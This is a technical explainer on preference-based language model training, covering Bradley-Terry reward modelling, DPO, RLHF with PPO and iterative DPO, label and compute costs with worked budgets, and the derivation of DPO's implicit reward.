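# Preference Data, Reward Models and Rollouts: The Cost Trade-off in Preference-Based Language Model Training

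## How preference labels train a language model

Preference-based training adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. To make a chat model, a developer first trains a network to predict text from a very large corpus, then fine-tunes it on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing it (supervised fine-tuning), and then trains it on preferences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places preference training between supervised fine-tuning and a newer stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preferences cover qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone, format and how much detail is enough.

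Every method in this family needs preference labels. A developer can fit the language model directly to existing labels, or pay to train a second network that scores responses and to generate new responses for it to score.

### One label

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. Response A is "Paris". Response B also gives Paris, and adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. An annotator picks B. In this example, adapted from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, the label consists only of the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice.

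Response A is correct, but B won, and the record doesn't show whether the annotator preferred B for its date, its landmark or its length. Lambert points out that the preferred response only has to beat the alternative on the screen, and that both may be right or both wrong. Some annotators also grade how strongly they prefer one response (early work on Anthropic's Claude models used an eight-point scale), but training usually reduces the grade to a win or loss. The annotator may also be another AI model, and most of the popular datasets for direct training on preferences now contain labels from AI models.

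People can struggle to give consistent fine-grained scores, which is a reason to collect comparisons even though a score out of ten would carry more information. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) saw this problem in early trials for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four responses, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Any account of how labels arise therefore has to allow for two careful people labelling the same pair differently.

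### From comparisons to rewards

The standard account is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the authors of a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a reward *r(x, y)*, a single number, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

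Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If response B has a reward of 1.5 and response A has a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 in 100 annotators would pick B. With equal rewards the prediction is 50 in 100, and with a difference of 3 it is 95. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73, so labels carry information only about the differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

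Training works in the other direction, inferring rewards from labels. For each pair, the developer computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks B and 1.31 if the annotator picks A. Lowering the average loss over thousands of pairs produces rewards that make the recorded choices more likely on average.

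Representing each response with one number is a strong assumption. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce the pattern. Lambert lists such cycles, along with preferences that shift with context and framing, among the ways real judgements violate the theory. The formula is still used because it is often a good enough approximation.

### The shared objective

The language model in training is the *policy*, written π: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from which training started. Preference training tries to make the policy's responses earn a high reward on average without letting the policy drift far from the reference model. In symbols:

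$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward when prompts come from a distribution ρ and responses come from the policy. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy shifts probability onto responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant β controls how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

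Say the policy gives response B with probability 4% where the reference model gave it with probability 1%. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. At β = 0.1 the penalty on that response is 0.14, which leaves 1.36 of its reward of 1.5. At β = 1 the penalty takes nearly everything and leaves 0.11. (Long responses have far smaller probabilities than these, but only the ratio matters.)

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It makes the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. In experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a text and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

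Nobody can observe *r*, so each method must replace it with something estimated from labels, and the methods differ in what they use.

### Three pipelines on the same labels

Take one fixed dataset, a set of labels bought up front with none added later, and one fine-tuned model to start from.

The pipeline that needs the least computation is direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the labels without a separate scoring network. Rearranging the objective shows that any policy defines an *implicit reward*, equal to β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). DPO puts this quantity into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy as if it were a classifier. For each pair, the training program computes the probability of both responses under the policy and the reference model, then updates the policy to widen the gap between their implicit rewards in favour of the preferred response.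 Pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly produce larger updates. Since the reference model never changes, the developer can compute its probabilities once and store them. The policy generates no text during training.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in its two-stage form, spends the labels on a *reward model* first. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, and developers commonly train it for a single pass through the labels to avoid overfitting. Then a loop begins:

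1. The program draws a prompt, and the policy generates a response to it. A response sampled in this way during training is a *rollout*.
2. The reward model scores the rollout, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes responses that scored better than expected more likely, and the loop starts again with the changed policy.

The classic algorithm for the third step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It needs an estimate of the expected score, which comes from a separate value network, so a run can involve four large networks at once. Rollouts also far outnumber labels. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million rollouts per run. Their style tasks needed 5,000 human comparisons, or one for every 400 rollouts, and summarization took 60,000, or one for every 33.

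Iterative DPO combines elements of both. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes the procedure. The developer fits a reward model to the labels once. The current policy then generates K responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects the pair with the strongest predicted preference, which under Bradley-Terry is the pair with the highest and lowest scores. If four responses score 0.2, 1.5, −0.4 and 0.9, the pair is 1.5 and −0.4, with a predicted preference of 87% for the first, and the other two responses are not used. Ordinary DPO on these new pairs updates the policy, and the next round starts from the updated policy, usually with prompts that earlier rounds have not used. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds in their experiments.

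The developer chooses the number of rounds. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that it is usually below ten, and notes that many machines can generate a round's responses in parallel because they all come from one snapshot of the policy. In that version, the reference model is also reset to the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limits drift within a round but only loosely limits total drift. At the other extreme, the developer samples new pairs at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as online DPO, which needs a reward model but no value network. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the versions in between "semi-online".

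| Pipeline | Paid for once | Paid for repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Responses to compare, preference labels, reference-model probabilities | Policy updates on the same pairs |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Responses to compare, preference labels, reward-model training | At every step: rollouts, scores, updates to the policy and (with PPO) the value network |
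| Iterative DPO | Responses to compare, preference labels, reward-model training | In every round: K rollouts per prompt, scores, a DPO run |

In all three rows the labels sit in the middle column. Everything on the right is computation.

### Early RLHF and the arrival of DPO

The pipeline with a reward model is the older one. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used it on a larger scale to train models to summarize Reddit posts, with 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size, trained only on example summaries, the figure was 43%. In 2022 OpenAI extended the method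 to instructions of every kind with InstructGPT, using about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. It then trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (May 2023), Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as "complex and often unstable" and introduced DPO, which pursues the same objective without reinforcement learning. Lambert recalls no influential model trained with DPO until that autumn, when the teams behind Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 found that it needed a much lower learning rate. Groups that could not afford the older pipeline then adopted DPO quickly, and variants of the loss multiplied through 2024. The textbook's November 2026 edition treats preference training as one stage among several, with most of the new work going into reinforcement learning on checkable problems. It still recommends DPO-style training on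 AI-labelled pairs as the starting point for most practitioners.

### Fresh responses and fresh labels

In current usage, *offline* training uses only responses collected beforehand, and *online* training samples new responses from the current policy. Neither term indicates whether anyone has judged the new responses, but older papers used the same terms to make that distinction.

Ziegler and colleagues used "offline" and "online" to describe how they collected labels. In their offline runs, the reward model learned only from comparisons between outputs of the original language model. In their online runs, they kept sending samples from the changing policy to human labellers and retrained the reward model 19 more times during training. Both kinds of run sampled rollouts throughout, so both were online by today's definition. Stiennon and colleagues likewise reported moving "entirely to the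 offline setting", by which they meant sending comparisons to labellers in large batches between training runs, but PPO still sampled new summaries during training.

Responses and labels can each be old or fresh, which gives four combinations. DPO on a fixed dataset uses old responses and old labels. RLHF with a frozen reward model, and iterative DPO as described above, use fresh responses and old labels. Ziegler and colleagues' "online" runs used fresh responses and fresh labels. Fresh labels on old responses are less common. Zhang and colleagues relabelled an existing Anthropic dataset of paired responses with a reward model that stood in for the true judge, so that they would know the right answer in their experiments.

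The combination of fresh responses and old labels is the easiest to misread. When a reward model scores a rollout, it extrapolates from pairs that annotators compared. Suppose a dataset is full of pairs like the one about Paris, in which the longer answer tends to win, and the policy begins to write three paragraphs about Paris. The reward model will score those paragraphs, quite possibly highly, although no person has read them.

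Zhang and colleagues make this point with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that passing data through a learned model cannot increase the information in it. Rollouts scored by a model fitted to the fixed dataset therefore add no new information about what people prefer, so if they improve the policy, the improvement has to come from something else. If the reward model learned from a larger outside collection of preferences, the developer has brought in more preference data, even if it spends the same amount on labels.

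*On-policy* also has a strict and a loose sense. In the strict sense, used in reinforcement learning, data are on-policy only if the current version of the policy produced them. Lambert explains that writers on preference training also apply the term to data from a close predecessor, such as the fine-tuned model just before preference training begins. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) classifies iterative DPO as on-policy. This is strictly true at the start of each round, but only loosely true by the end, when the policy has moved away from the snapshot that generated the pairs. In the loose sense, even a fixed dataset can be on-policy if the developer sampled its responses from the starting model. Training on it is still offline, and the data match the policy less closely with every update.

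## What labels, reward models and rollouts cost

With any of the three pipelines, the developer pays for labels. RLHF and iterative DPO add the cost of training a reward model and a further cost for every rollout, so the bill is

$$C = N_L\,p_L + C_{\mathrm{RM}} + N_R\,\big(c_{\mathrm{generate}} + c_{\mathrm{score}} + c_{\mathrm{learn}}\big)$$

where N_L is the number of labels, p_L is the price of each, C_RM is the cost of training the reward model and N_R is the number of rollouts. The bracket holds the cost of generating one rollout, scoring it and updating the policy on it. For DPO on a fixed dataset, the cost of a pass or two over the labelled pairs replaces everything after the first term. In iterative DPO the policy learns from only two of the K rollouts for each prompt, so the learning cost applies to those two. Salaries, failed runs and the search for good training settings are outside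 the equation.

A developer can generate more rollouts without buying more labels. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) started with 2,600 to 5,600 labels on each of four artificial tasks, where a program could compute the right label. In the runs with a frozen reward model, that model labelled 64,000 more pairs of rollouts. In a real project, these extra labels would require computation but no annotation.

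### Human labels

Most of the price of a human label pays for reading time. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares training on human and AI labels, estimates this price from Google Cloud's rates at the time. Google Cloud charged between $90 and $129 to classify 1,000 units of text, each 50 words long, or about $0.11 per unit. A Reddit post and its two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, which makes $0.67 per comparison, excluding the cost of training the annotators. Longer texts cost more. At the same rate, comparing two chat responses of 375 words each would cost about $1.64, excluding the prompt.

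More recent crowd prices come from simpler tasks. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that labeling 5,000 TikTok comments cost $416, or $0.083 each, at a wage of £9 an hour on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants. At that wage, $0.083 buys about 25 seconds of work. That may be long enough to decide whether a comment is hateful, but few people could compare two long answers that quickly.

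The quoted price also understates the cost of labels when the buyer has to discard some of them. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers judged whether the word "they" referred to one person or several, at $0.41 per example. The researchers paid every worker but kept only the answers of reliable workers, which raised the cost per usable label to $0.93. More carefully recruited local students cost $0.69 per example, so they were cheaper despite their higher quoted price. If a buyer keeps a fraction q of the labels, each usable one costs p_L / q, and q was about 0.44 for the crowdworkers.

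Expert labels cost far more. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge legal work written by an AI model. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. The researchers valued lawyers' time at $125 an hour if they were recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour if they worked at large firms, which puts a label at about $4 or $32. Nobody paid exactly these sums, since many of the lawyers worked for free. The median also doesn't reflect how long the slow cases took. Across all 3,069 judgements, about half of which were scores against a checklist, the imputed value averaged about $16. Checklist scores took a median of 4.73 minutes, so comparisons were cheaper.

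Lambert puts the 2026 price of human preference data in general at around $1 or more per label, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. These prices are higher than the crowd prices above, as one would expect for longer texts and more careful work.

### AI labels

The price of an AI judge's label also depends on length. In the 2023 estimate, GPT-4 cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens written (a token is a word or part of a word). The judge read 830 tokens, wrote 61 tokens of reasoning, and then repeated the task with the two summaries in the opposite order, because judges tend to favour one position. The two runs together cost just under $0.06. A year later, Singhal and colleagues paid $60 for 500 GPT-4 labels on chat responses, or $0.12 each.

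By 2026 the figure had fallen below $0.01, according to Lambert. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. These tasks differ too much to show a clear trend, and a judge that reads long responses or writes out its reasoning will cost more than one that labels a short comment. Still, an AI label now costs roughly one hundredth as much as a human one. Lambert counts preference pairs as free when a program can label them, for example by checking which response followed an instruction to answer in lower case.

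Developers still buy human labels despite this wide price gap. Lambert reports that AI-labelled preference data performs about as well as human-labelled data in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. He expects that projects which start with AI labels will probably add human ones as they grow. Developers also combine the two. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used human-verified labels to guide the AI labelling of millions of pairs.

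### Buying from a vendor

The equation assumes a constant price per label, p_L, but large buyers usually sign a contract with a data company rather than buying labels individually. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. At $1 to $10 per label, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 labels.

Getting a contract with a vendor can be difficult because vendors have a limited supply of trained annotators and tend to favour well-known customers and those with large budgets. However, they often discount the first batches to attract a new client. The buyer and vendor then agree on written instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases. For work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, the buyer has to reserve time with the vendor weeks ahead. Standard terms often forbid the buyer to publish the data.

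The early batches serve partly to correct the instructions, so the team expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. If it discards a fifth of all the labels, each usable label costs 25% more than the contract price. The team hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. If it doesn't, deliveries still continue, and annotators keep comparing responses from a model the team no longer trusts.

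Postponing a labeling order is hard because the vendor has already assigned its staff. Preference labels are most useful on responses from the model in training or a close relative, so if training is delayed, the labels can arrive too early. A team without a working training pipeline may find that its data is out of date by the time it can use it. Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never reaches a final model. For a first-time buyer, the cost of labels therefore depends as much on having a pipeline ready as on the price per label.

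### What has to fit in memory

Computing is easy to plan by comparison, but the networks have to fit on the hardware. PPO loads all four of its networks during training, as *PILAF* (2025) notes, while DPO needs only the policy and the reference model.

Counting networks understates the difference, because a network takes much more memory in training than when frozen. A frozen model commonly takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 18 gigabytes for 9 billion parameters, the size the table assumes for every network. Training it with the usual optimizer and mixed-precision arithmetic takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 144 gigabytes, because the program also stores a gradient, a high-precision copy and two running averages for each weight.

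| Network | DPO | PPO | GRPO or RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, in training | 144 GB | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Reference model, frozen | 18 GB | 18 GB | 18 GB |
| Reward model, frozen | – | 18 GB | 18 GB |
| Value network, in training | – | 144 GB | – |
| Total | 162 GB | 324 GB | 180 GB |

PPO needs twice the memory of DPO here, and nearly all of the difference comes from the value network. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* notes that two newer algorithms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), do without this network. They compare several responses to the same prompt and use the group's scores to judge which ones were better than expected. This brings reinforcement learning's memory use close to DPO's, but it doesn't close the gap in computation. DPO can save another 18 gigabytes by computing the reference model's probabilities in advance.

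These totals exclude the intermediate results of each training step and the cache a model builds while it generates text. They also assume that the developer trains every weight. Many of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so the optimizer needs far less memory.

PPO can be slow even when its networks fit in memory. *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that PPO took 730 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips and offline training took 65, each with 100,000 samples. PPO had to generate its samples during the run, and parts of the system sat idle waiting for results from others. The researchers had done little to optimize the PPO system, so this elevenfold gap is an early measurement and may not hold for current systems.

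### One bill, worked through

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 human labels at $0.10 to $0.70 each, roughly the range from a quick crowd label to the 2023 estimate for summaries. The labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000 in total. Labels for chat data would cost more, at least $100,000 at Lambert's price of $1 or more each.

The computing side needs more assumptions:

- The policy, reference model, reward model and value network each have 9 billion parameters, and the developer trains every weight.
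- Each response is 500 tokens long, and the cost of reading prompts is small enough to ignore.
- The policy generates one million rollouts, and training uses each of them once.
- Generating or reading a token takes 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6.
- Each GPU completes 10^14 useful operations per second, about a tenth of the peak rate that Nvidia advertises for its H100 chip.
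- A GPU-hour costs $3. This is an assumed round number, and the computing bill changes in proportion to it.

Generating the rollouts then takes

$$\frac{2 \times (9\times10^{9}) \times 500 \times 10^{6}}{10^{14}} = 90{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 25 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

and the same method gives the other entries.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate 200,000 responses for annotators to compare | 5 | $15 | Both |
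| Train on 100,000 pairs, with reference-model probabilities | 20 | $60 | DPO |
| Train the reward model on 100,000 pairs | 15 | $45 | PPO |
| Generate 1 million rollouts | 25 | $75 | PPO |
| Score them with the reward model | 25 | $75 | PPO |
| Compute reference-model probabilities for the KL penalty | 25 | $75 | PPO |
| Estimate expected scores with the value network | 25 | $75 | PPO |
| Update the policy | 75 | $225 | PPO |
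| Update the value network | 75 | $225 | PPO |

DPO takes 25 GPU-hours and costs $75, while RLHF with PPO takes 270 GPU-hours and costs $810. PPO needs almost eleven times the computation, but the extra $735 adds only 7% to the total bill with the cheapest labels and 1% with the most expensive. A developer in this position who chooses DPO to save money on computation saves very little, although a smaller team might still choose it for its simplicity or lower memory requirement.

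The choice of pipeline affects the total cost more when labels are cheap. If an AI judge supplies the same 100,000 labels at a tenth of a cent each, they cost $100, and the total is $175 for DPO and $910 for PPO, about five times as much.

GPU time also depends on the method. Without a value network, the rollout loop takes 150 GPU-hours instead of 250. Iterative DPO with the same million rollouts, four to a prompt, would take about 100, because the policy learns from only half of them. The Skywork reward models range from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, and using the smallest would cut scoring from 25 GPU-hours to under 2.

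The assumption most likely to be wrong is that every step runs at 10^14 operations per second. A program can process all 500 tokens in parallel when it scores a finished response or trains on it. But it has to generate tokens one at a time, and for each one the chip must read the model's weights from memory, so its arithmetic units can sit idle much of the time. Developers reduce this idle time by generating many responses at once. If generation still ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, it would take 250 GPU-hours, more than half of the loop's new total of 475. Counting operations alone can therefore greatly understate generation's share of the time.

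### Long outputs and large models

A reasoning model with 70 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens per response is about 7.8 times larger than the policy assumed so far, and its outputs are 20 times longer. If the other networks grow with it, every computing entry in the table rises by a factor of about 156. RLHF with PPO then takes 42,000 GPU-hours and costs $126,000, which is more than the highest label cost in the assumed range. DPO takes about 3,900 GPU-hours and costs under $12,000. The difference in computing cost between the two pipelines rises from $735 to about $114,000.

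The actual compute would probably be higher still, because the simple operation count leaves out relating each token to all the earlier ones, which takes rapidly more computation as length increases.

But the reversal depends on how much the annotators read. If they see only a short final answer, the price per label can stay the same. If they read two full outputs of about 7,500 words each, the 2023 rate implies almost $33 per comparison, or $3.3 million for the dataset, and labels again cost more than computation. Computation costs more when the model writes a lot and the judge reads little of it, or when the judge is a cheap program or model.

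Rollouts can also incur fees for outside services such as web search. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to research questions by searching the web. Fifty steps of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes, partly because the rollouts had to wait for search results. They then trained a model offline, first on 33,000 example searches and later with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs, and paid no search fees during training.

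Zhou and colleagues still needed live web searches, but offline training let them run the searches while making the dataset instead of during training. They had models search the web to produce the examples and the pairs. These searches only have to be done once, so the team can repeat the training as often as it likes without running them again. Others can do the same because the team released the data.

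### Whether annotation dominates

Some researchers leave computation out of the budget. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, state that "annotation dominates the total cost in post-training". Post-training is everything after the first training on general text. From their own run times and cloud prices, they estimate that computation costs between $0.00002 per example, for supervised fine-tuning of a 1-billion-parameter model, and $0.0003, for DPO on an 8-billion-parameter one. They put a human annotation at $0.50 to $1.00 and a synthetic one at about $0.001.

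The claim is hard to dispute for DPO with human labels. The cost calculation above gives $0.0006 per pair for a slightly larger model without LoRA, which is close to their measurement, and even the cheapest crowd label costs over a hundred times as much. However, their range for human labels isn't new evidence, because it comes from two earlier works, one of which is the 2023 estimate based on Google's price list.

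The claim is weaker for synthetic labels, where the margin over DPO is only about three to one. The stated range of computing costs also doesn't cover rollouts. In the worked bill, a rollout costs about $0.00045 to generate, score and learn from when there is no value network. Eight rollouts for one prompt would cost $0.0036, which is more than three times the price of a synthetic label but less than 1% of the price of a human label at $0.50.

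Wang and colleagues mainly studied how to divide an annotation budget between supervised examples and the preference or reinforcement learning stage that follows. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on as many as 15,000 examples, and gave the supervised stage 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the budget. On most tasks, 55% to 75% of the possible range of splits came within 10% of the best result, so the budget did not have to be split precisely.

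They then repeated part of the experiment with unequal prices, making a supervised example up to ten times as expensive as a preference label, and the range of good splits generally widened. A developer can also find a good split on a small model and use it for a larger one. This procedure met a 5% tolerance in 94% of the cases they checked. As they acknowledge, they studied only how to divide annotation money and deliberately left out training time. The search for a good split can itself take a lot of computing. Their study used somewhere between hundreds and thousands of training runs, which are not included in the budgets it compares.

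### Learned feedback on a fixed compute budget

A developer with a fixed amount of GPU time must divide it among rollouts, updates and scoring. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held the total roughly constant and measured how much went to each. They trained Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using GRPO and LoRA. Some runs scored the answers with rules, which took almost no GPU time. Others used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, a network that scores the intermediate steps of a solution.

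Their estimate charges the reward model for every token that the policy generates:

$$F_{\mathrm{total}} = c_{\mathrm{fwd}}\,(N+R)\,T_{\mathrm{rollout}} + c_{\mathrm{bwd}}\,N f\,T_{\mathrm{update}}$$

N and R are the parameter counts of the policy and the reward model, and the two T terms are the numbers of tokens generated and tokens used for training. The constants c_fwd and c_bwd are the operations per parameter per token for each kind of work, and f, a little over 0.85, accounts for LoRA's small saving during updates. R is zero when a rule replaces the reward model.

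For the 3-billion-parameter policy, updates took about 72% of the computation in the best runs with rule-based rewards and about 44% in the best runs with the process reward model. Wilhelm and Kao attribute the lower share to the computation needed for the feedback, not to a smaller need for learning. The formula is consistent with this explanation. It gives nearly the same two figures without any experiment, if generating takes 2 operations per parameter and training takes 6, as in the worked example, and if training uses every generated token. The reward model would then take about 39% of the computation, so the same total would allow 39% fewer rollouts and updates.

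The size of the policy has a similar effect. The 7-billion-parameter model received about a fifth as many updates as the 1.5-billion-parameter one so that both stayed within the same budget.

The process reward model's feedback was expensive and did not clearly improve results enough to justify the expense. On 500 test problems, the best run with the process reward model solved 71.4%, while the best runs with each of the three kinds of rule solved 69.8% to 70.8%. Sampling error on a test of that size is about two percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

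In mathematics, a developer can score answers with the rule instead of a reward model. No rule can assess tone or helpfulness, so a developer doing preference training with rollouts needs a learned scorer, but can choose a smaller one. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model in this example with a 0.6-billion-parameter one would reduce the scoring share from 39% to about 5%.

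## The implicit reward in a fixed preference dataset

A developer who trains with DPO on labels bought up front never fits a separate reward model. The labels still shape a reward, which is implicit in the ratio between the trained policy's probabilities and the reference model's. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which Lambert repeats line by line, shows where this ratio comes from and how much of the reward the labels leave undetermined.

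### From a reward to the best policy

Suppose the developer knew the true reward *r*. For a single prompt *x*, the shared objective is then to choose the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first step is to move the reward inside the logarithm, by writing *r* as β log exp(*r*/β). The objective becomes

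$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for responses with a high reward. These scaled values don't sum to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

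With this substitution, the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from π to π\*. The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

For example, suppose the reference model gives only two answers to the question about the capital of France, each half the time: a short one with a reward of 0.5 and a long one with a reward of 1.5. At β = 1, Z is 3.07 and the best policy writes the long answer 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, it writes the long answer more than 99.99% of the time.

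A real model can write far more than two answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^2500 possible texts of 500 tokens, and Z(x) is a sum over all of them. This sum is infeasible to compute exactly, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation, so the formula for π\* is of little direct use for training.

### From the policy back to the reward

DPO avoids the problem by solving the same equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

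$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward of π\*. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so the unknown term cancels. In the example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are −0.62 for the short answer and 0.38 for the long one. Each is 1.12 below the true reward, so the difference between the two implicit rewards is still exactly 1.

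The cancellation works only because each label compares two responses to the same prompt. The cancellation also means that implicit rewards for different prompts are not on a common scale.

The last step replaces π\* with the policy in training, π_θ, where θ stands for the model's weights. If r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward of this policy, the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the dataset D becomes

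$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost.

*Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this change of variables excludes no reward function, because every reward function is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted labels nor the best policy. The proof assumes that the reference model gives every response a positive probability and that the policy can represent any distribution, but real networks don't meet the second condition.

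### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each pair changes the policy:

$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the weights against the gradient, so each update pushes the log probability of the preferred response up and that of the rejected response down. Because both probabilities depend on the same weights, an update can fail to have this effect, and the preferred response can even become less likely.

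The factor σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) weights each pair's contribution to the gradient. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.2 when the policy ranks a pair correctly with an implicit reward gap of 1.39, and rises to 0.8 when it ranks the pair incorrectly by the same amount. Rafailov and his co-authors found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

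The weight depends on the policy's current error, not on how much better the preferred response was. As Lambert notes, DPO treats every pair in the dataset equally.

### One labelled pair and a third response

For example, a new prompt might have three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators compare A with B many times and prefer A 80% of the time, but they never see C.

Labels favouring A increase the reward gap between A and B, and labels favouring B decrease it. The two effects balance when 0.8 × σ(−gap) = 0.2 × σ(gap), which happens when the policy's predicted preference for A equals the 80% share of labels favouring A. The reward gap is then ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

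To produce this gap, the policy has to change its odds of writing A rather than B. The implicit reward multiplies the log ratio by β, so the odds must rise by a factor of exp(1.39/β), or 4^(1/β), relative to the reference model. The sentiment experiments in *Direct Preference Optimization* used four values of β, which would have these effects:

| β | Factor by which the odds of A over B must rise |
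|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 0.1 | about 1 million |
| 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.3 |

At β = 0.1 the factor is 4^10, or 1,048,576. If the reference model wrote A and B equally often, the trained policy would write A about a million times as often as B, even though a fifth of the annotators preferred B. The share of responses matches the share of labels only at β = 1. Reinforcement learning with a reward gap of 1.39 and the same β has the same optimum, so this effect isn't specific to DPO.

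For long responses, a factor of a million takes only a small change in each token's probability, because a response's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. If A and B are each 200 tokens long, making every token of A 3.5% more likely and every token of B 3.4% less likely is enough. For one-word answers, the same factor has to come from changes to only one or two tokens in each answer.

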